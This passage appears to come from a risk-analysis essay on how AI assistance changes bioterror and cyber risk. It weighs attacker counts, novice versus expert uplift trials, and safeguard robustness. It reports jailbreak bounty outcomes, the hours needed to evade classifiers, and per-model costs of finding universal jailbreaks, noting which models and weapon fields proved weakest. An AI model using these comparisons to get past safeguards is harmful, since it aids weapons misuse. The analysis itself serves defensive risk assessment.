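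Righetti makes a rough allowance for this. In his main AI scenario, far more people without PhDs can make a virus, and he also doubles their rate of intent. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Without the doubling, his central figures give about 0.7%, so about a third of the final risk comes from a guess that intent doubles. He also varied ability and intent for STEM graduates alone. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if 10% of them can make a virus, and below 33,000 if one in a million is willing to try, but exceed 100,000 if both are true.

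Tests that measure only how long testers take to get past a safeguard can't detect any effect it has on how many people try.

### How long would they keep trying?

Righetti also estimates what share of the people who have already put in one month would carry on. He uses this estimate of persistence to judge how many people would succeed in the laboratory.

| Months of effort | Share who would go that far (90% interval) | Past attackers | Survey of experts and forecasters |
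| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32% (20% to 60%) | 46% to 58% | about 35% |
| 6 | 16% (7% to 40%) | 37% to 64% | about 15% |
| 12 | 8% (2% to 30%) | 5% to 45% | about 5% |
| 24 | 4% (1% to 20%) | 5% to 25% | about 1% |

In his estimate, each doubling of the time halves the number of people still trying. He stops at two years because by then an untrained person could be well on the way to being trained.

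The figures for past attackers cover bombers as well as people who pursued biological weapons. Hadshar judged from public accounts how long each had prepared. These figures probably overstate persistence, because people who give up after six weeks rarely leave enough evidence for anyone to write about them. As a check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Those studies have far better data, but it is unclear whether people planning mass murder give up as easily as dieters. Righetti assumes that all three groups of potential attackers are equally persistent, but notes that PhDs may persist longer because they expect to succeed.

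The uplift model needs a curve like this for f(t), the distribution of attackers' time. If we apply the halving rule and cap everyone's time at 24 months, the 8% who last a year do about 40% of all the work. In the earlier example of a one-time barrier and a per-request toll, the better safeguard changed when between 4% and 5% of attackers were willing to spend about a year. Righetti's central estimate is above that point, but his interval runs from 2% to 30%, so it doesn't settle which safeguard would be better. His percentages also leave out everyone who quits in the first month. Including them would make the share who last a year smaller and closer to the crossover.

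### Is the number of attackers close to zero?

Some biosecurity researchers are struck by how little bioterrorism there is. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of a research group called the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism" because they're busy, and that the few who do rarely have the skills and resources. The United States trains nearly 10,000 biological and biomedical PhDs every year, but its deadliest modern bioweapon attack, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them to cause harm.

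There are good reasons why few people would want to use a contagious virus as a weapon. It would kill people on the attacker's own side too, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which is contagious. A bomb is also easier to make and more certain to work. But Righetti notes that lone attackers may regard fewer people as their own side, and that a few ideologies, such as those of doomsday cults, treat mass death as the goal.

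The rarity of past attacks is fairly strong evidence that few experts would attempt mass harm. Tens of thousands of people have had the training for decades, and almost none of them have used it to kill. Righetti's estimate of one attempt by a PhD every 22 years fits that record. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. The evidence is much weaker for novices because they lack the ability to attack, so hundreds of them could be willing and the record would look the same. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei as fearing that there are "potentially a large number" of malicious but otherwise average people to whom AI could give the missing skill. He doesn't offer an estimate, and nobody can check one against history.

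Fifty years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker don't narrow down the overall risk much either. If the yearly chance of one were 5%, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in fifty years. At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, that chance would be 93%. The techniques for building viruses from scratch have existed for only part of that time, so the useful record is shorter than fifty years.

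If the number of attackers is near zero, a biological safeguard stops nobody in most years, so the case for having one depends on how large a disaster it could prevent. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths.

### Cyber attackers are many, and hard to count in another way

Europol, the European Union's police agency, reports more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and a steady rise in attacks in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). Ransomware crews lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Europol also describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime and says AI tools are lowering the barrier to entry for cybercriminals.

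AI companies see some of these people directly. The 832 accounts mentioned earlier were "just a subset" of those Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026, the ones with enough detail for its analysts to study the attackers' techniques. The analysts recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. So one company banned over 800 accounts for cyber misuse in about a year, while Righetti's central estimate is fewer than three would-be epidemic attackers worldwide. Cyber operations are also the largest section of Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), but the company chooses which cases to publish, so the section's length is weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

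None of these figures is a count of people. A ransomware brand may rent its software to many affiliates, and Europol sees overlaps between different brands and the people who work for them. Account totals are an even poorer guide to the number of people. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran a service with 40,000 SIM cards registered to people in more than 80 countries. Criminals had used it to open more than 49 million online accounts. A provider that bans 832 accounts may have stopped 832 people, or far fewer people who each opened several.

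Most of these attackers also aren't after mass harm. Financial gain is still the main motive for cyberattacks, according to Europol, so only an unknown fraction of attackers would want to shut down a hospital or a power grid for its own sake. But motive is becoming a less useful way to tell attackers apart. Europol finds that actors engaged in hybrid threats, which mix cyberattacks with other kinds of pressure on a country, increasingly use criminal networks as proxies for disruptive operations, so a group that wants only money can cause the same damage as one that wants chaos.

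Arresting cybercriminals may not reduce their numbers for long. After police closed Archetyp Market, a dark-web drug market with over 600,000 users, in June 2025, two other large markets shut down. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November. Europol takes this as a sign that users move to other markets when one closes. Most of this trade is in drugs, but Europol describes the same pattern in the forums where aspiring hackers find tutorials and recruiters.

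Another problem with using ban counts to measure the base rate is that they depend on how well a company detects misuse. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. If next year's figure is 1,600, there may be about twice as many attackers, or Anthropic may have become about twice as good at finding them. Outside estimates don't resolve this, because the experts who estimated cyber risk for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers.

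## How skilled are they, and whom does AI help most?

Righetti expects two or three would-be epidemic attackers each year. Their chances of success vary widely, so how much an AI system adds to the risk depends on whom it helps. Researchers disagree about whom it helps most, partly because they have run careful experiments on novices but hardly any on experts.

### Who could succeed without AI?

Righetti estimates what share of each group could make a known virus in a working laboratory with no police to worry about.

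| Group | Share who could make the virus (90% interval) | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 20% (5% to 50%) | 33,000 |
| STEM graduates | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | 250,000 |
| Others | 0.05% (0.005% to 0.2%) | 130,000 |

STEM graduates with enough money outnumber PhDs by more than 100 to 1. Righetti writes that the ratio falls to about 5 to 1 among people who could make the virus, though his table gives between 7 and 8 to 1. He thinks two-thirds of the PhDs who could make the virus would also get past practical obstacles, compared with a third of such STEM graduates. (His summary table labels these figures as the share who would be caught, but his totals fit the opposite reading better.) He also thinks PhDs are ten times as likely to try. With both differences included, PhDs pose about three times as much risk as STEM graduates.

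The success rates are uncertain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. In an earlier study, 12 experts put novices' chances at 0 to 5% and those of highly skilled people at 55 to 75%. Answers to Righetti's survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs. He also made rough estimates from error rates in other technical jobs, such as surgery, and got 0.02% and 13%. All three sets of estimates put the more skilled group well ahead, but the size of the gap varies enormously.

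A novice's chance of success also depends heavily on persistence. The median survey respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. According to the same survey, only about 15% of attackers would keep going for six months, but they would account for about 85% of the successes by STEM graduates. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed novices up a lot in their first three to six months to make a large difference, since most would give up after that.

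### What is a percentage point worth?

We can compare uplift between groups by asking how much risk one extra percentage point of success adds in each. On Righetti's central figures, about 0.6 STEM graduates and 0.045 PhDs would start an attempt in a year. If we also allow for the practical obstacles, one extra point for STEM graduates adds as much risk as nearly seven for PhDs. An AI system that raised PhDs' chance of success by 20 points and STEM graduates' by 3 would therefore help an individual expert far more than an individual novice, but it would add about the same risk in each group.

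This exchange rate depends on the intent rates, which are the weakest numbers in the model. The assassination-plot figures, once corrected, suggest that STEM graduates try at a rate of 0.005 per million per year instead of 0.03. If so, a point is worth about the same in both groups, and it matters a great deal whether AI gives more points to experts or to novices.

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes large gains for people with and without PhDs. PhDs go from 20% to 40%, STEM graduates from 1% to 11%, and everyone else to about 1%. The scenario also assumes that intent doubles among people without PhDs. The PhDs' share of the total risk falls from about 70% to less than a fifth, even though they gain the most percentage points. Righetti chose these gains to show what would follow if an AI system were that helpful, and he didn't measure them.

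His model also leaves out experts who use AI to make something more dangerous than they could have made before, because it covers only people making known viruses. He therefore suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

### Novices do well on written tests

The best evidence that AI turns novices into experts comes from tests of knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 difficult questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading virologists who took parts of the test scored 22% on average. Novices who used AI scored 28%, according to a May 2026 Hindustan Times article, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

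The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In that study, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems with either AI and the internet or the internet alone, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Across all the tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). On the virology test, novices without AI scored about 5%. Novices with AI also outscored the experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

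The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds. Only ten novices, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests. They had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. More importantly, the experts weren't allowed to use AI. The tests therefore show that novices with AI can beat experts without it, but not whether AI helps novices or experts more.

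AI alone often did better than novices using it. The Hindustan Times reports that the latest models at the time scored 55% to 61% on the virology test. Copying a model's answers would have scored at least 55%, 50 points more than an unaided novice and 33 more than an unaided expert. Novices have more to gain on a written test because the AI can do the whole task and they start lower. Making a virus also requires someone to carry out the plan and notice when it is wrong.

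### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured help from nearly unprotected models.

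Participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks working on five tasks, without a teacher or written instructions. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But they often failed at the DNA task, where the models gave them wrong sequences and materials.

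The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer participants succeeded. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

The trial's researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the results. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.3 times, with an upper limit of 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, that would be a gain of about 2 percentage points, or 9 at the upper limit. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, had set a gain of 10 points among STEM graduates as the sign of a dangerous "AI lab coach", though for a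 flu virus and over three months. The trial's upper limit is close to that threshold, but its central estimate is far below it.

Help with some steps may matter more to a real attacker than to a participant in an eight-week trial. The participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory, roughly a month of full-time work. Someone who got further with AI might have finished in another two months, but the trial can't show whether they would. The trial also left out work that could make this help matter less to an attacker. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

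The participants who used AI more didn't do better. In the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to check, AI didn't help people with more biology or AI experience noticeably more than it helped the rest. This is weak evidence about experts, since even the most experienced participants were beginners.

### Would newer models help novices more?

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and there are good reasons to think newer ones would do better. In November 2026, in a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks to find out why so many people with AI had failed at the DNA task (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

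Planning was harder, and the hands-on work easier, than the original analysis had suggested. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for the task, 56 seemed to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished.

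That figure is an upper limit, as Rodriguez and colleagues recognise, because the people who found the right plan were probably more capable than average, and those who made planning mistakes might have made mistakes at the bench too. The DNA task is also only one of the three in the core sequence, so doubling its success rate wouldn't necessarily double the number who produced a virus. But the reanalysis suggests that the models' bad advice caused a good part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The older models were also much worse at handling badly worded questions, which novices presumably ask more often.

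Findings about AI often go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures of ability, such as inventing references or making arithmetic mistakes. The wrong sequences in the laboratory trial look like the same kind of failure.

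Better advice wouldn't remove the need for hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 SecureBio article, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that this barrier is lower than critics think. They say that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without supervision, and can follow a protocol reliably and recognise common failures within weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol takes months to years, and learning to work out why something new has failed takes years. In their view, the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

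If they are right about the simplest route, persistence matters more than talent. Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers would put in three months, so a barrier that takes weeks to months to cross would stop many people but not most of the determined ones. Hong and colleagues' results partly fit this. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, but very few in either group completed all three tasks, even with the equipment laid out for them.

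Even the newest models make mistakes that a biologist would catch. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well AI can plan laboratory work with DNA, reports that the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable protocol 27% of the time. Given ten tries at each of 50 problems, it solved 36 at least once. The typical failure was a near miss, with an error that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for. This test is harder than the DNA task in Active Site's trial, which the researchers had simplified, so newer models could still get that task right.

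These results also suggest one reason experts might gain more. An expert who can recognise a sound plan could ask the model ten times and pick out a good one, getting a usable plan for up to 72% of the problems. A novice who can't tell the plans apart would have to guess, or test each one in the laboratory, which takes weeks and materials. A model that reliably checked its own plans would remove much of the expert's advantage.

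We may soon know more about novices. Hindustan Times reports that Active Site plans to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, although four new leading models came out in the six months it took to publish the first. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR still considers it an open question how to teach novices to use new models.

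### If novices gained five times as much

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of Active Site's study found that AI made novices five times as successful, this result would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The forecasters expected a fivefold gain to only double the risk, and Righetti's model gives nearly the same answer because PhDs account for most of its baseline risk. If we multiply the success rate of everyone without a PhD by five and leave the PhDs as they are, the total risk becomes about 2.1 times as high. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the forecasters were considering outbreaks in general and Righetti's model covers only lone attackers and very small groups. But the calculation shows why it is important to measure uplift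 for experts, because a trial that tests only novices can find a large relative gain while leaving out the group that accounts for most of the baseline risk.

### What do experts gain?

Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training can use AI better, because they can judge its answers and ask more precise questions. Cassidy Nelson, director of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have better chances of uplift than the novices in the trial. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, says that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

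The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested its own models with PhD-level biologists. According to Hindustan Times, those who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than those who used only the internet, but every protocol contained critical errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models were overconfident and tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. In another test, biologists used Mythos to draw up a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Human judges found flaws in even the best plans, and one evaluator said that some of the steps Mythos suggested "would actually guarantee failure".

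In these tests, AI helped experts work faster and write better protocols but did not, as far as anyone could tell, give them a working one. The tests may understate the real gain, because the judges marked a document, while an expert in a laboratory would test the protocol and correct its errors. Saving time also matters for people who would otherwise give up. Experts start with a higher chance of success, so a modest proportional improvement can add many percentage points. If a PhD's chance rose from 20% to 24%, the gain would be twice the 2 points suggested by the trial for novices.

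Nobody has yet tested whether AI makes trained biologists more likely to succeed at lab work, as Active Site did for beginners. The case that experts gain more is based on written protocols and on the reasonable idea that people with good judgment get more use from an adviser that is sometimes wrong. Written tests support the case that novices gain more, as does a trial in which they gained little from models that are now out of date.

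### Cyberattackers, from amateurs to states

In cybersecurity, two skill groups are too few to be useful. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a scale of operational capacity from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, top-priority operations by institutions with strong cyber capabilities. Its scenarios include ransomware by OC3 attackers and the disruption of infrastructure by OC4 attackers. The scale measures resources and organisation as well as skill, which suits cybersecurity because a criminal gang may have talented programmers but not the time or money of an intelligence agency.

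The SaferAI team built nine scenarios and split each into attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. They first estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI, using case studies and threat intelligence, with a specialist reviewing each scenario. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve cybersecurity test problems of a given difficulty.

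For one scenario, nine experts answered that question in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between. Doing this for every scenario would have been slow, so the team also had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans about the chance of success. They gave lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers, and they were less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable AI.

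AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but which attackers gained more, low-level or high-level, depended on the kind of attack. A developer therefore can't assume that its cyber safeguards should always target amateurs or always target professionals. The finding is tentative because most of the estimates came from language models, and the team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

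The estimates also describe AI systems of 2025. The team expected risk to be much higher if AI could reliably solve every problem in its two sets of tests. The systems of late 2026 are probably closer to doing so, as Mythos Preview's simulated network attacks suggest. The 2025 estimates don't show whether the extra gain would go mainly to amateurs or to professionals.

The lone operators in Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse could be amateurs whom AI has made more capable, or skilled people using AI to run campaigns that once needed a team. In the second case, AI would be helping professionals rather than beginners. To tell these apart, Anthropic's investigators would have to know how skilled each operator was before using AI.

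The SaferAI team separates three kinds of gain. AI can make an attack more likely to succeed, let an attacker launch more attacks, or bring larger and better-defended victims within reach. An OC1 attacker who becomes able to break into a company has gained in the first and third ways. A ransomware gang that already succeeds often may gain mostly in the second, by attacking more victims with the same staff. Counting only the chance of success would miss most of the gang's benefit, even though that benefit could lead to more damage than the OC1 attacker's.

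### Skill in biology and skill with AI

All of these comparisons sort attackers by how much they know about the field they want to misuse, but getting past a safeguard requires a different skill. In the uplift model, knowledge of biology affects the success curves, while knowledge of how AI systems behave affects how long it takes to evade the safeguards. A person may have one without the other. Righetti sorts people by education because the literature and the data do, and he notes that other ways of sorting them could be useful.

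The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were all novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models, including people who test AI systems for weaknesses professionally. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. They were answering test questions, not asking for help with a weapon, so the models may have been less likely to refuse. Still, a lack of biology training didn't prevent most participants from getting answers.

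A third skill is getting good work out of an AI system that is willing to help. People who are good at this may also be good at getting past safeguards, since both skills come from long experience with AI. Assuming that everyone gains equally from AI would then make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose 100 biology novices use a system, and 10 of them are so good with AI that it adds four times as much to their chances of success as it adds to the others'. A safeguard stops 90% of the added harm from the other 90 and 20% of the added harm from these 10. If everyone gained equally from AI, it would remove 83% of the added harm. Because the 10 skilled users account for almost a third of that harm, it removes about 68%.

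Nobody knows how common such people are among attackers. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that there isn't yet good evidence on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or "AI power users" who know how to get the best out of a model. In Active Site's trial, participants who used AI more weren't more successful, but four hours of training probably didn't produce many power users.

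## Whom do refusal training and classifiers stop?

Refusal training and classifiers both respond to what a person asks and what the model answers. A novice who needs the model's help at every stage has to get past them repeatedly, while an expert who is stuck at two or three points needs only a few answers. In theory, these safeguards should therefore hinder novices most. Anthropic's researchers quantified this effect for novices in 2025, and their figures also give a rough idea of the effect on experts.

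### Fifty steps or three

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two classifiers that guarded one of Anthropic's models. One read the user's request, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway through. The researchers were most worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They argue that a non-expert needs such a method, because AI can only help that person much if its answers are detailed, cover almost every question that comes up, and are reliable, since a non-expert can't check them.

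To roughly estimate risk from the test results, they imagine a project whose steps must all succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets an answer as detailed as an unprotected model would give, and 50% of the time if the answer has half the detail. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six out of ten questions, so they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one 40% of the time. On average, a step then succeeds 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of the time.

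Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, which is about 7.7%, to 0.77⁵⁰, which is about 0.0002%. That is a fall of about 36,000-fold. (Sharma and colleagues give a median fall of five orders of magnitude, or roughly 100,000-fold. The average fall is smaller because a few lucky attackers get detailed answers at far more than 60% of the steps, and expected harm depends on the average.)

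The paper has no calculation for someone who needs less help, but we can add one. If a trained biologist can do 47 of the 50 steps alone and needs the model for the other 3, the classifiers reduce the chance of getting through those 3 from 0.95³, or 86%, to 0.77³, or 46%. They remove a little under half of the biologist's chance, compared with almost all of the novice's.

This assumes that the expert would always fail those three steps without AI, which is probably too pessimistic. If the expert could do each step unaided 60% of the time, and relied on their own judgment whenever the model's answer was poor, the classifiers would still remove about half of the uplift. So access controls or detection would have to stop more than about half of the harm that experts do with AI to work better against them than a classifier like this one.

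### Are the steps really independent?

Sharma and colleagues call their calculation illustrative and list its simplifications. One is that success or failure at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. The size of the gap between novices and experts depends heavily on this assumption. The table extends their numbers to two other cases, and each cell gives the chance of success without classifiers and then with them.

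| Assumption | Needs help with 50 steps | Needs help with 3 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent steps, one try at each | 7.7% to 0.0002% (loses over 99.99%) | 86% to 46% (loses 47%) |
| Independent steps, two tries at each | 88% to 6.6% (loses 93%) | 99% to 85% (loses 14%) |
| One try at each, but a method of evasion works on every step or on none | 7.7% to 4.6% (loses 40%) | 86% to 56% (loses 34%) |

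The second row allows for people who fail at a step and try again. A single retry cuts the novice's loss from 36,000-fold to about 13-fold, which is still large. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts could recover from some mistakes by asking more questions. But a novice may not notice a mistake until several steps later, when it is too late to retry, and then the first row is more accurate.

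In the third row, 60% of attackers find a method that gets them detailed answers throughout, and the other 40% get half-detailed answers throughout. The classifiers now cut the chance of success by 40% for someone who needs 50 steps and by 34% for someone who needs 3, so they hinder novices only slightly more than experts. The one-time barrier and the per-request toll differ in the same way, since a novice has to find a method only once if it works on everything.

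Some steps are also harder to get help with than others. An expert's three steps are likely to be specialised, and a classifier may guard those most closely. If so, the expert would lose more than 47%.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is a check on the other numbers. With models almost free of safeguards, 5.2% of novices completed the sequence of three tasks. That would fit a 95% success rate per step if the sequence had about 58 steps, which isn't absurd. But about as many novices, 6.6%, finished without any AI, though they were slower at growing cells. On Sharma and colleagues' numbers, an attacker who gets less than half the detail succeeds at only 5% of steps and would practically never finish. The real novices could also use the internet and their own judgment. The step model therefore probably exaggerated how much a classifier reduced novices' chances in mid-2025. Newer models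 give better advice, so a novice who loses access to one loses more.

### What the testers managed

The 60% came from a bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate, from participants' own reports, that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

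Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's. At full detail, the best single report covered five questions, and the best participant covered six across all their reports. Getting an answer to a single question was much easier. Of the 85 reports that counted, more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest question with at least half the detail, and four contained one to the hardest. This supports the idea that someone who needs one or two answers has a much better chance than someone who needs ten, although Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers that passed were less useful than their grading system suggested.

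They also compared classifiers with refusal training by running a random tenth of the testers' prompts on several versions of the model. With no safety training, the model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 16% of them. This figure was low because many of the prompts no longer asked quite what the original question had. Refusal training cut the rate to about 14%, adding a classifier on requests cut it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on replies cut it to 0.5%. In a separate automated test on chemical weapons, a model with refusal training alone blocked 14% of evasion attempts, and the same model with improved classifiers blocked 95%.

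Refusal training looks weak in both tests, but the tests include only attempts by people or programs already trying to get past it. They leave out people who ask a plain question, get a refusal and give up. Refusal training probably stops many of these people, but estimates of the base rate leave them out too, because those estimates count only people who have already put in weeks of effort. Refusal training may keep some of the people who give up from becoming attackers, but nobody has measured how many.

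### Evasion cost in hours and dollars

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the 40-fold rise in evasion time mentioned earlier. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system, but needed more than 7 hours and a new method to get past the newer one's safeguards. AISI's testers have found a general way past the safeguards of every system they have tested.

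In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured cost in dollars instead. In July 2026 they ran automated attacks on four leading models in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted a method as general if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one field.

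| Model tested | General methods found in 1,000 random attempts | General methods found in 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

Across the models, the estimated cost varies by more than a hundredfold. For the two models in the last rows, Timm and colleagues could estimate only a minimum, because no method they tried worked. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. They also left out more powerful methods, which adjust to the model's responses, and AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated method could defeat the best-defended systems. The zeros therefore mean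 that a moderately equipped attacker would have trouble, but not that a very capable one would.

The headline prices are also a poor guide to biology, the field where novices cause the most concern. Expert-guided attempts found ten general methods for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, they found a similar or higher number on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. So $58 buys a general method for some kinds of misuse, but not for the kind that Righetti's model covers. AISI likewise found it much easier to get past safeguards outside biology, even on the same system. It also found that more capable models are hardly any harder to get past (capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness), and concluded that robustness depends on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

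These delays are short compared with the time a serious attacker would spend. How much they reduce risk depends on how many times longer a novice would take than an expert, which nobody knows. In the earlier example of 100 novices, 90 of whom would give up after 120 hours, a one-time delay of 7 hours removed about 2% of the risk. AISI expects that a novice would need "far longer" than its experts but gives no multiple. If novices needed ten times as long, or 70 hours, the same safeguard would remove about 23% of the risk. If they needed a hundred times as long, or 700 hours, it would remove more than half, because the 90 less patient novices would all give up on the AI system before getting anything from it.

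### Do the testers resemble real attackers?

Most of the people who test safeguards are good at evading them, unlike the biology novices who worry Anthropic. Anthropic chose its participants partly for experience. Most had tried to get past language models' safeguards before, and a fair number described themselves as full-time bug-bounty hunters. AISI's testers are professionals.

Testers also get help that attackers don't. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed, and let them resubmit. A real novice would have no one to tell them whether an answer was any good. This help makes the measured time too short. That is the safer error for a developer estimating risk, but it misleads anyone comparing safeguards, because it makes classifiers look worse against novices than they are.

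However, testers had less to gain than a determined attacker, and they could stop once an answer had half the detail. Sharma and colleagues recognise that people with stronger incentives might find better methods. A $15,000 bounty pays for a few weeks of a professional's time, so few participants would have spent months on the problem, whereas Righetti expects about a third of attackers to do so.

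Timm and colleagues' two kinds of search come closest to a comparison of skill. The random search stands in for someone who has a good toolkit but no idea which parts of it work, and the expert-guided attempts for someone who does know. On Grok 4.5, about one random attempt in 16 produced a general method, compared with about three in four of the guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were one in 56 and nearly one in two. Skill made a difference of 12 to 26 times, but even the unskilled search was cheap. On the two strongest models, neither kind of search found anything, so the test can't show how much skill would help there. The fields where random search did well were also the ones where the experts did well, which suggests that the experts were finding the same weak points faster. (A real novice would need the toolkit first, and the dollar figures assume that they have it.)

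Skill at evading safeguards and skill at biology may not go together, as the previous section explained, so it is risky to put all experts in one column of a comparison. A virologist with no experience of AI systems might take as long as any novice to get past a classifier, but would then need fewer answers from the AI. Someone who tests AI systems for a living might get past the classifier in an afternoon but then need hundreds of answers. The step model covers how many answers each person needs, and the figures in hours and dollars cover how long it takes to get them.

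### Did novices get past the safeguards easily?

Zhang and colleagues found that nearly 90% of novices with AI had little difficulty with safeguards, which appears to contradict the idea that content-based safeguards stop novices. They conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use.

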